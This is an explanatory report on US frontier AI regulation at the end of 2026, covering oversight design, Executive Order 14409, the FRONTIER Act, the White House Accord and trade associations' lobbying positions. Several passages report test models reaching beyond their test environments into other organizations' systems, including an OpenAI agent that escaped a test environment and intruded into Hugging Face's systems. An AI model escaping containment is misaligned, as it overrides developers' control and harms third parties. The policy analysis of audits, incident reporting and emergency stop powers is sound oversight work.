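# Regulating frontier AI: the parts of an oversight system and what trade associations ask for

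## What frontier AI is and how it is regulated at the end of 2026

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules governments apply to companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, in early December 2026, it consists of a few state laws, an executive order and a signed pledge. Congress has several bills before it but has enacted none. Trade associations, which companies join and fund to represent their shared interests to governments, are trying to influence what Congress does next, as are the developers, safety groups and the states.

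A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. That level changes every few months, so legislators usually define the term by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce the model. California, New York and Illinois all set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The first bipartisan federal draft used the same figure, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of that draft with the state laws. Engineers often estimate a language model's training compute at six operations per weight per fragment of training text. By that estimate, a model with a trillion weights would take almost exactly 10^26 operations to train on 17 trillion fragments.

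A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training and can remove its safeguards, so frontier laws treat the theft of weights as a safety matter as well as a commercial one.

Frontier AI rules apply almost entirely to developers, which build or train models, rather than to deployers, which use them in a product, a service or their own operations. OpenAI is both, because it trains the models behind ChatGPT and sells ChatGPT. A bank that builds a customer-service tool on an OpenAI model is only a deployer.

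The rules target a few dangers. A model might give someone the expertise to make a biological or chemical weapon. It might find and exploit flaws in software, for a user or on its own. Or its developer might lose control of it, meaning the model acts against the developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot readily stop. Legislators call these dangers catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind.

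Privacy, biased hiring software and child safety are separate subjects with their own bills (the Future of Privacy Forum counted five major federal proposals on chatbots alone). Those harms mostly reach people through a finished product, one case at a time, so a regulator can respond as complaints come in. That would be too late for a catastrophic incident, which could also begin inside the developer's laboratory before any customer has used the model. Frontier laws therefore also cover a developer's internal use of its models.

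### Six questions for an oversight system

Anyone designing oversight of frontier developers has to answer six questions, and most disputes in this field are about one of the six.

1. Who is covered? A legislator can draw the line by training compute, by the company's revenue or research spending, or by what the model can do in tests. A low line catches start-ups. A line based only on compute can miss a capable model that someone trained cheaply.
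2. By what standard? Existing state laws mostly have each developer write its own safety framework, a document setting out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The alternative is a common bar that government or a standards body sets. The usual federal candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models.
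3. Checked by whom? The developer can check itself, hire an auditor, submit to government testers, or answer to an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that government licenses to judge whether the safety measures are adequate.
4. Reporting what? Some duties concern routine publication. Others concern critical safety incidents, such as theft of weights or loss of control of a model, which a developer must report to government by a deadline.
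5. Stopped by whom? Fines arrive after the harm. An emergency order, by which government suspends or restricts a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, is meant to arrive before it.
6. Under which government's law? Congress can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. A federal floor lets states adopt stricter rules and a federal ceiling does not.

The answers constrain each other. If the only standard is the developer's own framework, an outside auditor can check whether the company followed it but can say little about whether the framework is good enough. An agency's power to stop a model is of little use if the agency learns of the danger weeks late.

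### From the 2023 pledges to the FRONTIER Act

The federal government began by seeking safety commitments from companies. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained them from Meta, Google, OpenAI and others, and that September from Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five more companies. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* pointed out that companies would face no punishment for failing to follow through. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 went further, but President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. NIST also made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company and did not let the public see the results.

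Binding rules came from the states, and Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie gives their dates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and notify the state of critical incidents. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has passed a narrower one on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The states could pass these laws because the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

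In a legislative framework for AI published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans in using AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hardly any of this concerns catastrophic risk. Politicians of the two parties can easily mean different things when they say they favor "AI legislation".

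The administration took its first real step on frontier models on June 2, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Most of the order deals with defending government networks, but Section 3 concerns developers. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may then help choose those partners, with the security of critical infrastructure in mind.

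Every step is voluntary for the developer. The threshold is based on capability, whereas the states use compute, and outsiders cannot know where it lies because the tests are classified. The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had 90 days. Some officials had compared the coming system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve drugs before sale, but Tech Policy Press found that both the May draft and the final text expressly forbid that kind of system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026).

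The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, identified three ways the arrangement could leave gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the agencies could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Another limit is that the tests measure only cyber capability, so a model dangerous only for its knowledge of pathogens would not meet the threshold.

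In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. On July 23, they and four colleagues introduced its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reporting, under a single national standard. The bill addresses each of the six questions but has not become law.

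### The incidents and the White House Accord

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models being tested had reached beyond their test environments, in several cases into other organizations' systems. Loss of control had been the easiest frontier risk to dismiss as speculation. After the disclosures, members of both parties could cite actual events when they called for audits, incident reports and powers to stop a model.

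The response in Congress did not follow party lines. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another Senate draft, which might require government approval before the launch of certain models. The White House camp was less enthusiastic. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called talk of human extinction a "hoax", as quoted by White in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. But he said federal rules were possible if they made sense.

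On September 29 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the phrase in the Accord covers AI in general. Elsewhere "superintelligence" still means AI that exceeds human intelligence, as it does in the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban it.

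The signatories accepted four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out from the document:

- internal controls that monitor each model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to technical systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed;
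- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord is vaguer than the June order but broader, since it also covers biological and chemical risks and the model's own conduct. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company picks its own auditor, who judges whether the company's controls work as the company intended, so modest controls could pass.

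In early October Trump announced a federal task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). By mid-October it had started work with a 120-day deadline and told the laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 its members met the six signatories and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters (*US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

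Unlike a statute such as California's, under which a developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, neither Trump's order nor the Accord sets penalties for developers. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind a private company only by using a power that Congress has already granted, as Biden's 2023 order did when it used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on very large training runs. Section 3 of Trump's order imposes no such requirement and, under Section 3(c), does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under Section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A later president can also revoke it with a signature, as happened to Biden's order.

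The Accord has even less force behind it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Its text does raise the possibility of binding rules later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. That displeasure may matter. The president has instructed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the government is a customer, and the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But such pressure depends on who holds office and what they want, and it gives neither companies nor the public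 a rule they can rely on.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The November 3 elections left them with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will choose which bills get hearings and votes, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, four more than the party has. Trump can also veto what passes, and an override takes two-thirds of each house. A frontier AI statute in the next two years therefore needs either his signature or the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

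Some Republicans sound willing to talk. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that Cruz hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. But Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to leave stricter state laws in place, and may go ahead without Obernolte. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would let the government block models that failed independent safety tests, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported. Casar responded that slowing development was insufficient and repeated his call for a ban.

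Voters clearly care about AI, but it is less clear what they want done about it. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI had developed too fast. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Their answers could reflect fear of the technology or anger about data centers' effect on local electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence of a mandate for frontier rules in particular. As of December 4, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on the core ideas for a final bill or on whether the bill should override state law.

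The states may well act first. Democrats flipped six governorships, bringing their total to 30, took full control of government in six more states, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

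## The trade associations and what they ask for

The technology industry's trade associations seem, from their public statements, to worry more about the growing number of state laws than about any particular safety rule. When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026, the Consumer Technology Association, or CTA (2026), named avoiding a patchwork of state laws as a key goal. TechNet, a network of technology chief executives and other senior executives, also used the word "patchwork". The associations have said far less about what a federal law should require of a frontier developer, largely because of who their members are.

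### Who the associations represent

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents companies that sell software to other companies. Goodloe (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Kate Goodloe* that companies in every sector use the technology BSA's members make. BSA (2026) listed 44 members in a July 2026 letter to the Senate. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, which develop general-purpose models. Many of the other members, such as Docusign, Dropbox, Workday, Zoom and the accounting firm EY, mainly build on models or buy them. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list.

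The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has a more varied membership. Its 80 members include chipmakers, cloud companies, application developers and frontier laboratories, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Intel. CTA is larger, with more than 1,200 member companies according to its *Statement of the Consumer Technology Association* (2026). They range from start-ups to global brands. CTA also owns CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and NetChoice are other technology groups with Washington operations.

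The US Chamber of Commerce represents business in general, so most of its members are AI customers. Its December 2024 statement, *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI*, called for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach to AI governance". This approach suits hospitals and insurers, which already have regulators, but it is harder to apply to a frontier developer, whose model belongs to no sector until someone uses it. The Chamber had already asked the Senate in 2023 for a Commerce Department office to coordinate AI policy outside security matters (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025), a request consistent with the 2024 statement.

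*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 200 start-ups, investors and growing companies had launched the Little Tech Association, whose members include Y Combinator, Replit and Yelp. The group exists partly because smaller firms did not think the established associations represented them. It lobbies for stronger competition policy and open AI systems, both of which could hurt the largest members of BSA and ITI.

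Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models. Unlike lobbying associations, which try to change the text of bills, the Forum does technical work. Its members compare ways of testing models, share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and try to work out what good practice looks like. If Congress tells developers to follow industry best practice, though, whoever wrote down that practice will have influenced the law without lobbying.

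### How they settle and press a position

An association needs a position that all its members can accept. ITI (2025) described itself in a letter as "consensus-driven" and said the letter gave its members' collective opinions, which might not be those of any one company. A chipmaker, a cloud provider and a frontier laboratory can easily agree that 50 different state laws would be a nuisance, but they have much less reason to agree on who should audit the laboratory. When members disagree on a question, a consensus-driven association tends to leave it out of the letter or offer to "work with" a bill's sponsors on it. A vague passage in an association's statement may therefore reflect a disagreement among members as much as a lack of interest.

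Associations use the same few methods: statements on the day a bill appears, letters to committees, testimony and private comments on drafts. Some also oppose bills in individual states. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5 at a hearing in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lamont signed it. CCIA also asked the Supreme Court to block a Texas law that makes app stores verify users' ages, and Lau and colleagues reported that the court declined.

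The associations also sign joint statements. BSA, CCIA and CTA signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Business Associations Welcome Federal Data Privacy Legislation*, as did groups representing hotel owners, oil companies and car makers. A long list of signatories shows legislators how broad the support is, although one large company may belong to several of the groups listed.

Lobbying and election spending are reported separately. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an association that employs lobbyists files quarterly reports listing its total lobbying spending and the bills it discussed. It does not have to disclose which side it took or how much it spent on each bill, so a filing that lists the FRONTIER Act and 30 other bills does not show how much was spent on the FRONTIER Act. Political committees report to the Federal Election Commission. One type, the super PAC, can raise and spend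 unlimited sums on advertising for or against candidates, provided it does not coordinate with them. AI company executives and investors can fund a super PAC without going through a trade association, and its advertisements do not show what BSA or ITI has asked Congress to do.

### BSA's seven priorities

BSA wrote on July 10 to Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat. It asked for rules that vary with risk, responsibilities that fit each company's role, relevant transparency disclosures, technical marking of AI-generated content, targeted protections for frontier models, a national standard, and measures to speed up AI adoption.

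BSA's most general request is that requirements vary with the risk of each use of AI, since budget forecasting raises fewer concerns than running critical infrastructure or deciding who qualifies for an important opportunity.

BSA's request for "role-based" responsibilities most clearly reflects its mixed membership of companies that sell AI models and companies that buy them. BSA distinguishes developers, which know how they designed and trained a model; integrators, which know how they changed a system; and deployers, which know how people use it. BSA wants each to carry only the duties it has the information to fulfil. Without this division, Workday or Zoom might have to document the training of a model that OpenAI built. OpenAI also benefits, because it would not have to answer for everything its customers do. The division matters less for the FRONTIER Act, which already puts its duties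 on developers, than for bills on hiring software or chatbots, where legislators have to choose between the company that made the model and the company that used it.

On transparency, BSA accepts that a regulator may request internal documents when it suspects a violation, with protection for trade secrets. It opposes routine, proactive reporting to the government, which it considers burdensome and likely to lead to accidental disclosure. This position is reasonable for ordinary business software but works poorly for frontier models. While a developer is using a model only internally, a regulator might have no grounds to suspect a violation, and so could not request documents.

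BSA does make a partial exception for frontier models. It allows that safety measures "may be appropriate" for those posing material national security risks, and attaches several conditions:

- The law should target expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or with advanced cyberattacks.
- A model should fall under the law only if it exceeds a high compute threshold and an evaluation of its capabilities confirms the risk.
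- Any duty to report incidents should be narrow, covering events such as the theft or unauthorized modification of model weights.
- Developers should have enough time to report, should report to one national body, and should not have to duplicate existing cybersecurity reports.

The double test would cover fewer models than the states' compute threshold does, and it would still miss dangerous models trained with little compute. BSA's list of dangers also leaves out loss of control, perhaps partly because of the letter's timing. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed the intrusion into its systems on July 16, six days after the letter, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own agent was responsible. That agent had escaped from a test environment without anyone stealing or altering weights, so the incident would not match BSA's examples. But these were only examples, and BSA could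 accept a longer list.

BSA ends the letter's frontier passage by saying that language models "are not, and never will be, a standalone cybersecurity solution" and that defenders need further layers of protection for networks, cloud services and devices. Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, Okta and TrendAI, all BSA members, sell products that provide such protection. The advice may well be sound, but it also seems like something those members would want in the letter.

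BSA asks Congress for a national standard that covers both the development and the use of AI and displaces "corresponding" state obligations. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, had described the aim in March as "Preemption with Precision", with some flexibility left to the states, in BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026). The two statements are compatible if "corresponding" refers only to state rules that Congress has replaced. But covering the use of AI takes the standard well beyond frontier safety, into areas where BSA's software companies have far more at stake.

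The remaining requests have little to do with catastrophic risk. BSA favors putting machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio and video, using an open standard such as C2PA, a format for recording where content came from. It opposes mandatory visible labels because people can easily remove or fake them. To speed up AI adoption, it supports research funding, training for workers, better labor statistics and a permanent national service that gives researchers access to computing. It also mentions writing CAISI into law.

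In the letter, BSA took no position on independent audits or on who should be able to stop a model. Five weeks earlier, it had told the sponsors of the June draft that it wanted to comment on auditing, so it evidently had views on that subject.

### ITI before the Senate Banking Committee

Mike Flynn, a senior vice president of ITI, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, a week after the Great American AI Act draft came out. The main idea of *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026) is the "AI stack", which has five layers: infrastructure; data; model development; applications; and governance, security and trust. A rule aimed at one layer affects the others. In Flynn's example, regulating models would change how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centers, which in turn would change the market for chips.

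The argument gives every ITI member a reason to care about frontier regulation, including the many that will never train a frontier model. It is weaker as guidance for Congress, because rules for almost any product affect its suppliers, and Flynn did not estimate the size of any particular AI rule's effect. A duty to report stolen weights would presumably affect demand for chips very little, while a power to delay a model's release might affect it considerably.

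On frontier safety, Flynn praised Trump's June executive order and asked Congress to put CAISI into law and increase its funding. He also wanted a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to lapse on September 30. The act reduces the legal risk for companies that share information about software flaws and threats. He also asked Congress to address distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. He was concerned about foreign adversaries copying American models this way, but wanted Congress to consult industry before writing any rule.

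Most of the testimony concerned trade and investment. ITI supports a $215 million increase in the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Flynn argued that the bureau needs more staff and resources to handle a growing number of license applications. ITI also wants Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories, reform permitting, expand the electricity grid and secure supplies of critical minerals. It criticized the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track exported AI chips, arguing that foreign buyers would see American technology as under government control. Flynn pointed to European fears of an American "kill switch" over cloud services. Foreign customers who rely on a frontier model could have the same fear about a federal power to suspend it, although Flynn did not make that connection.

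Flynn took no position on compute thresholds, audits, mandatory incident reports, stopping a model or preemption. The Banking Committee handles export controls, so ITI had good reason to focus on chips and trade there, and his silence on preemption is poor evidence of ITI's view.

The associations come closest to agreeing on frontier-model policy in their support for CAISI. In its statement in Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), SIIA backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the center statutory authority, and complained that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times the center's staff and funding. Two safety groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed the same bill. The associations and safety groups can all support a better-funded center as long as cooperation with it is voluntary. Agreement is harder to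 maintain once the center licenses auditors or receives mandatory reports, as it would have under the June draft.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The industry's bargaining position had weakened by June 2026. In May 2025 the chair and vice chair of CTA's Entrepreneur Council, West and Bernards (2025), endorsed the proposed freeze on state AI laws and warned Congress against "a labyrinth of state laws". The freeze would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal safety duties. After the Senate rejected it, an association that wanted preemption had to expect some federal duties in return.

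The June draft offered that exchange. It ran to 269 pages, with separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). States would lose the power to regulate model development for three years. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits by licensed private verifiers, with penalties of $1 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

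The associations responded warmly to the draft, but none endorsed it exactly as written. BSA (2026) called it "credible and substantive" and praised the provisions on CAISI, workforce development, research and information sharing. It reserved comment on model definitions, thresholds, auditing and reporting, which cover most of what a frontier developer would have to do. CTA and TechNet welcomed the attempt at national rules and said they looked forward to further discussion. NetChoice applauded the federal standard but made the most specific objection, to an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements that might expose trade secrets.

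Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept only the frontier provisions. According to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Lori Trahan, the sponsors had narrowed the preemption of state law and sharpened the provisions on auditing and reporting in response to feedback. The new bill gave the associations less of the preemption they had welcomed and more of the auditing that NetChoice had criticized. It also dropped the workforce and research measures that BSA had praised.

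TechNet responded to both versions. In June it wanted national rules that avoided "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". In July it did not mention state laws. It called the earlier proposal "a constructive starting point" and welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation", praising the discussion rather than the bill. This looks like a slight cooling. The narrower preemption is a likely but unconfirmed explanation, since TechNet gave no reason and its June statement had also stopped short of an endorsement.

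BSA's July letter predates the FRONTIER Act, so it offers another way to judge the bill. The bill meets BSA's request for a single national recipient of incident reports, because developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its preemption falls well short of what BSA requested. The bill would displace new state duties only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, whereas BSA had asked for a standard that also covered the use of AI.

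Safety groups, by contrast, supported the bill. Trahan's office published praise from nine organizations, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill yet introduced anywhere. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favors light regulation, also approved. None of the nine was a trade association. Trahan's office chose whom to quote, so this does not prove that the associations opposed the bill, but the office would have had good reason to publish a warm industry endorsement if it had one.

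Most association members would have had no duties under the bill. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said it applied to "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Most members therefore had little reason to worry about its audits, and its passage would not have benefited them much after its preemption was narrowed.

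Trahan summarized her rewrite on November 19, according to Broadband Breakfast. It would turn the remaining preemption into a floor. For CTA, which called for "one rulebook for AI" in March (CTA, 2026), this would leave the main problem in place, because companies would have to follow both a new federal law and the state laws.

### Positions on the six questions

The table covers the letters, statements and testimony cited above. "Silent" means the association took no position in them. The table leaves out the US Chamber, whose call for sector-specific rules came before both bills.

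| Association | Who is covered | Safety standard | Who checks | Reports to government | Who can stop a model | State or federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | Models above a high compute threshold that also pose a tested security risk | Supports developing standards and best practices | Wanted to comment on audits; gave no view | Narrow incidents, to one national body | Silent | Federal standard displacing corresponding state duties |
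| ITI | Silent | CAISI develops security standards | CAISI, with more funding | Legal protection for sharing cyber threats | Silent | Silent |
| TechNet | Silent | Silent | Federal framework for evaluation; evaluator unnamed | Silent | Silent | National rules, no patchwork |
| CCIA | Silent | Rules calibrated to risk | Silent | Silent | Silent | Federal preemption |
| SIIA | Silent | NIST guidance and benchmarks | NIST and CAISI assess security risks | Silent | Silent | Silent |
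| CTA | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | One national framework |
| NetChoice | Silent | Silent | Wants the June draft's audits changed | Wants data-sharing duties changed | Silent | Federal standard |

None of the seven addressed who should be able to stop a model. Most of these documents were written before the Hugging Face incident, when the question seemed less urgent, and an association may prefer to object privately if it expects the public to disagree. Neither explanation shows what position the associations would take on an emergency order if Congress were about to vote on one.

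### Where developers part from their associations

OpenAI belongs to both BSA and ITI, and in September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules. BSA also wants a national standard, so the call is consistent with its letter. But BSA had conceded only that frontier measures might be appropriate in some circumstances, and ITI had praised a voluntary arrangement. A company that has stated its own position on safety rules may find its association's letter useful mainly on other subjects, such as content labels or tax credits.

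Anthropic's disagreement with the associations is sharper because it concerns state law. Lau and colleagues reported that the company backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and that it was the first major laboratory to endorse the Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said the company was looking for bills that would meaningfully raise "the bar on safety for the most capable AI systems". During the same months, CCIA was trying to stop Connecticut's law, arguing that it would fragment regulation.

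OpenAI has a different approach, which it calls "reverse federalism". It tries to persuade states to adopt a common baseline, so that companies get uniform rules even if Congress does nothing. That would give the associations much of what they want from preemption, but only while every state kept to the baseline, and Anthropic is encouraging states to go beyond it. Anthropic's outline for federal legislation also covers the power to block a model, which none of the seven associations in the table addressed.

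Commercial interest can explain part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for regulation. Both already employ safety teams and write safety frameworks, so a law that requires these would cost them less than it would cost a smaller competitor starting from nothing. They also gain if the public trusts frontier models. This does not show that their safety concerns are insincere, and a strict testing rule could delay their own products. But a developer's support for a regulation does not by itself prove that the regulation is demanding.

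Developers also disagree about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In July more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging the Trump administration to preserve access to them. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei said the company opposed a categorical ban but wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Such testing would be awkward for a company that publishes its weights, because it cannot recall them if a later test finds a danger. The Little Tech Association warned that a ban on Chinese open models would cripple start-ups that depend on their low prices.

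Some of the laboratories' staff have taken positions that no trade association has adopted. In July, more than 1,100 researchers and executives at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI. They wanted governments to keep the option of gaining time if systems became too powerful to manage safely, but they did not ask for a pause.

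## Which developers and models the rules cover

Whether a frontier AI law covers a company depends on a few numbers in the law's definitions, and industry opposition has already changed some of them. In 2025 California's legislature raised the annual revenue threshold for large developers in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists this among several changes that responded to "opposition concerns". At the time, CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Neither has publicly said whom a federal law should cover.

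Frontier AI laws differ more on whom and what they cover than on most other questions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington research institute, found that governments were converging on methods but not on what to govern. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

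### What each measure catches and misses

After his veto, Newsom convened a working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It compares thresholds based on the developer, the cost of building a model, the model's properties and its effects. It treats training compute as the most attractive cost measure but recommends combining it with other measures.

A compute threshold is practical because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it, so a law can apply from the first day of training. But compute is only a proxy for danger, so a threshold can cover a large model that is harmless and miss a smaller one that is dangerous.

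Legislators can also set the threshold in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). To compare this with 10^26 operations, suppose a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so the two thresholds are currently close, but they will diverge. If the price of computing halves, the same training run costs about $69 million, which is below the dollar threshold, but the compute threshold still covers it.

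Revenue is easy to verify, and a company with plenty of it can afford lawyers and auditors. But revenue measures commercial success, and a laboratory funded by investors or a company that gives its model weights away may have almost none. A revenue test can also cover a company because of income unrelated to AI. California counts all gross revenue, so a supermarket chain that trained one model using more than 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer because of its grocery sales.

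Research spending is closer to what produces a capable model, and developers incur it before they have customers. But it is difficult to account for, because a company may use the same data center to train models and to answer customers' questions, and someone has to decide how much of the cost counts as development.

Of these measures, a model's tested capability is the most direct indicator of danger, which is why the June executive order uses it for cyber risks. It is also the hardest to apply in time.

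Most proposals combine a test of the model with a test of the company. Utah's HB 286 followed the California pattern but died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers companies that develop very large models and meet either of two company tests, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

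| Law or proposal | Test of the model | Test of the company |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year, for the heavier duties |
| Utah HB 286 (failed) | More than 10^26 operations | At least $500 million a year, for the heaviest duties |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months, for the heavier duties |
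| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in training compute | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Anthropic's framework | "Very large" models | Over $500 million a year from AI, or over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| June executive order | Classified cyber tests | None |

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun training, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification. A foundation model must have broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses, so a system trained only on genetic sequences to design proteins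 would probably fall outside the definition, regardless of how much compute it took or what it could design.

Two higher tiers depend on a company's gross revenue and AI-related development spending, including those of its affiliates, over the preceding 36 months. A large frontier developer has both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large frontier developer has both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The figures are recalculated on the first day of every month.

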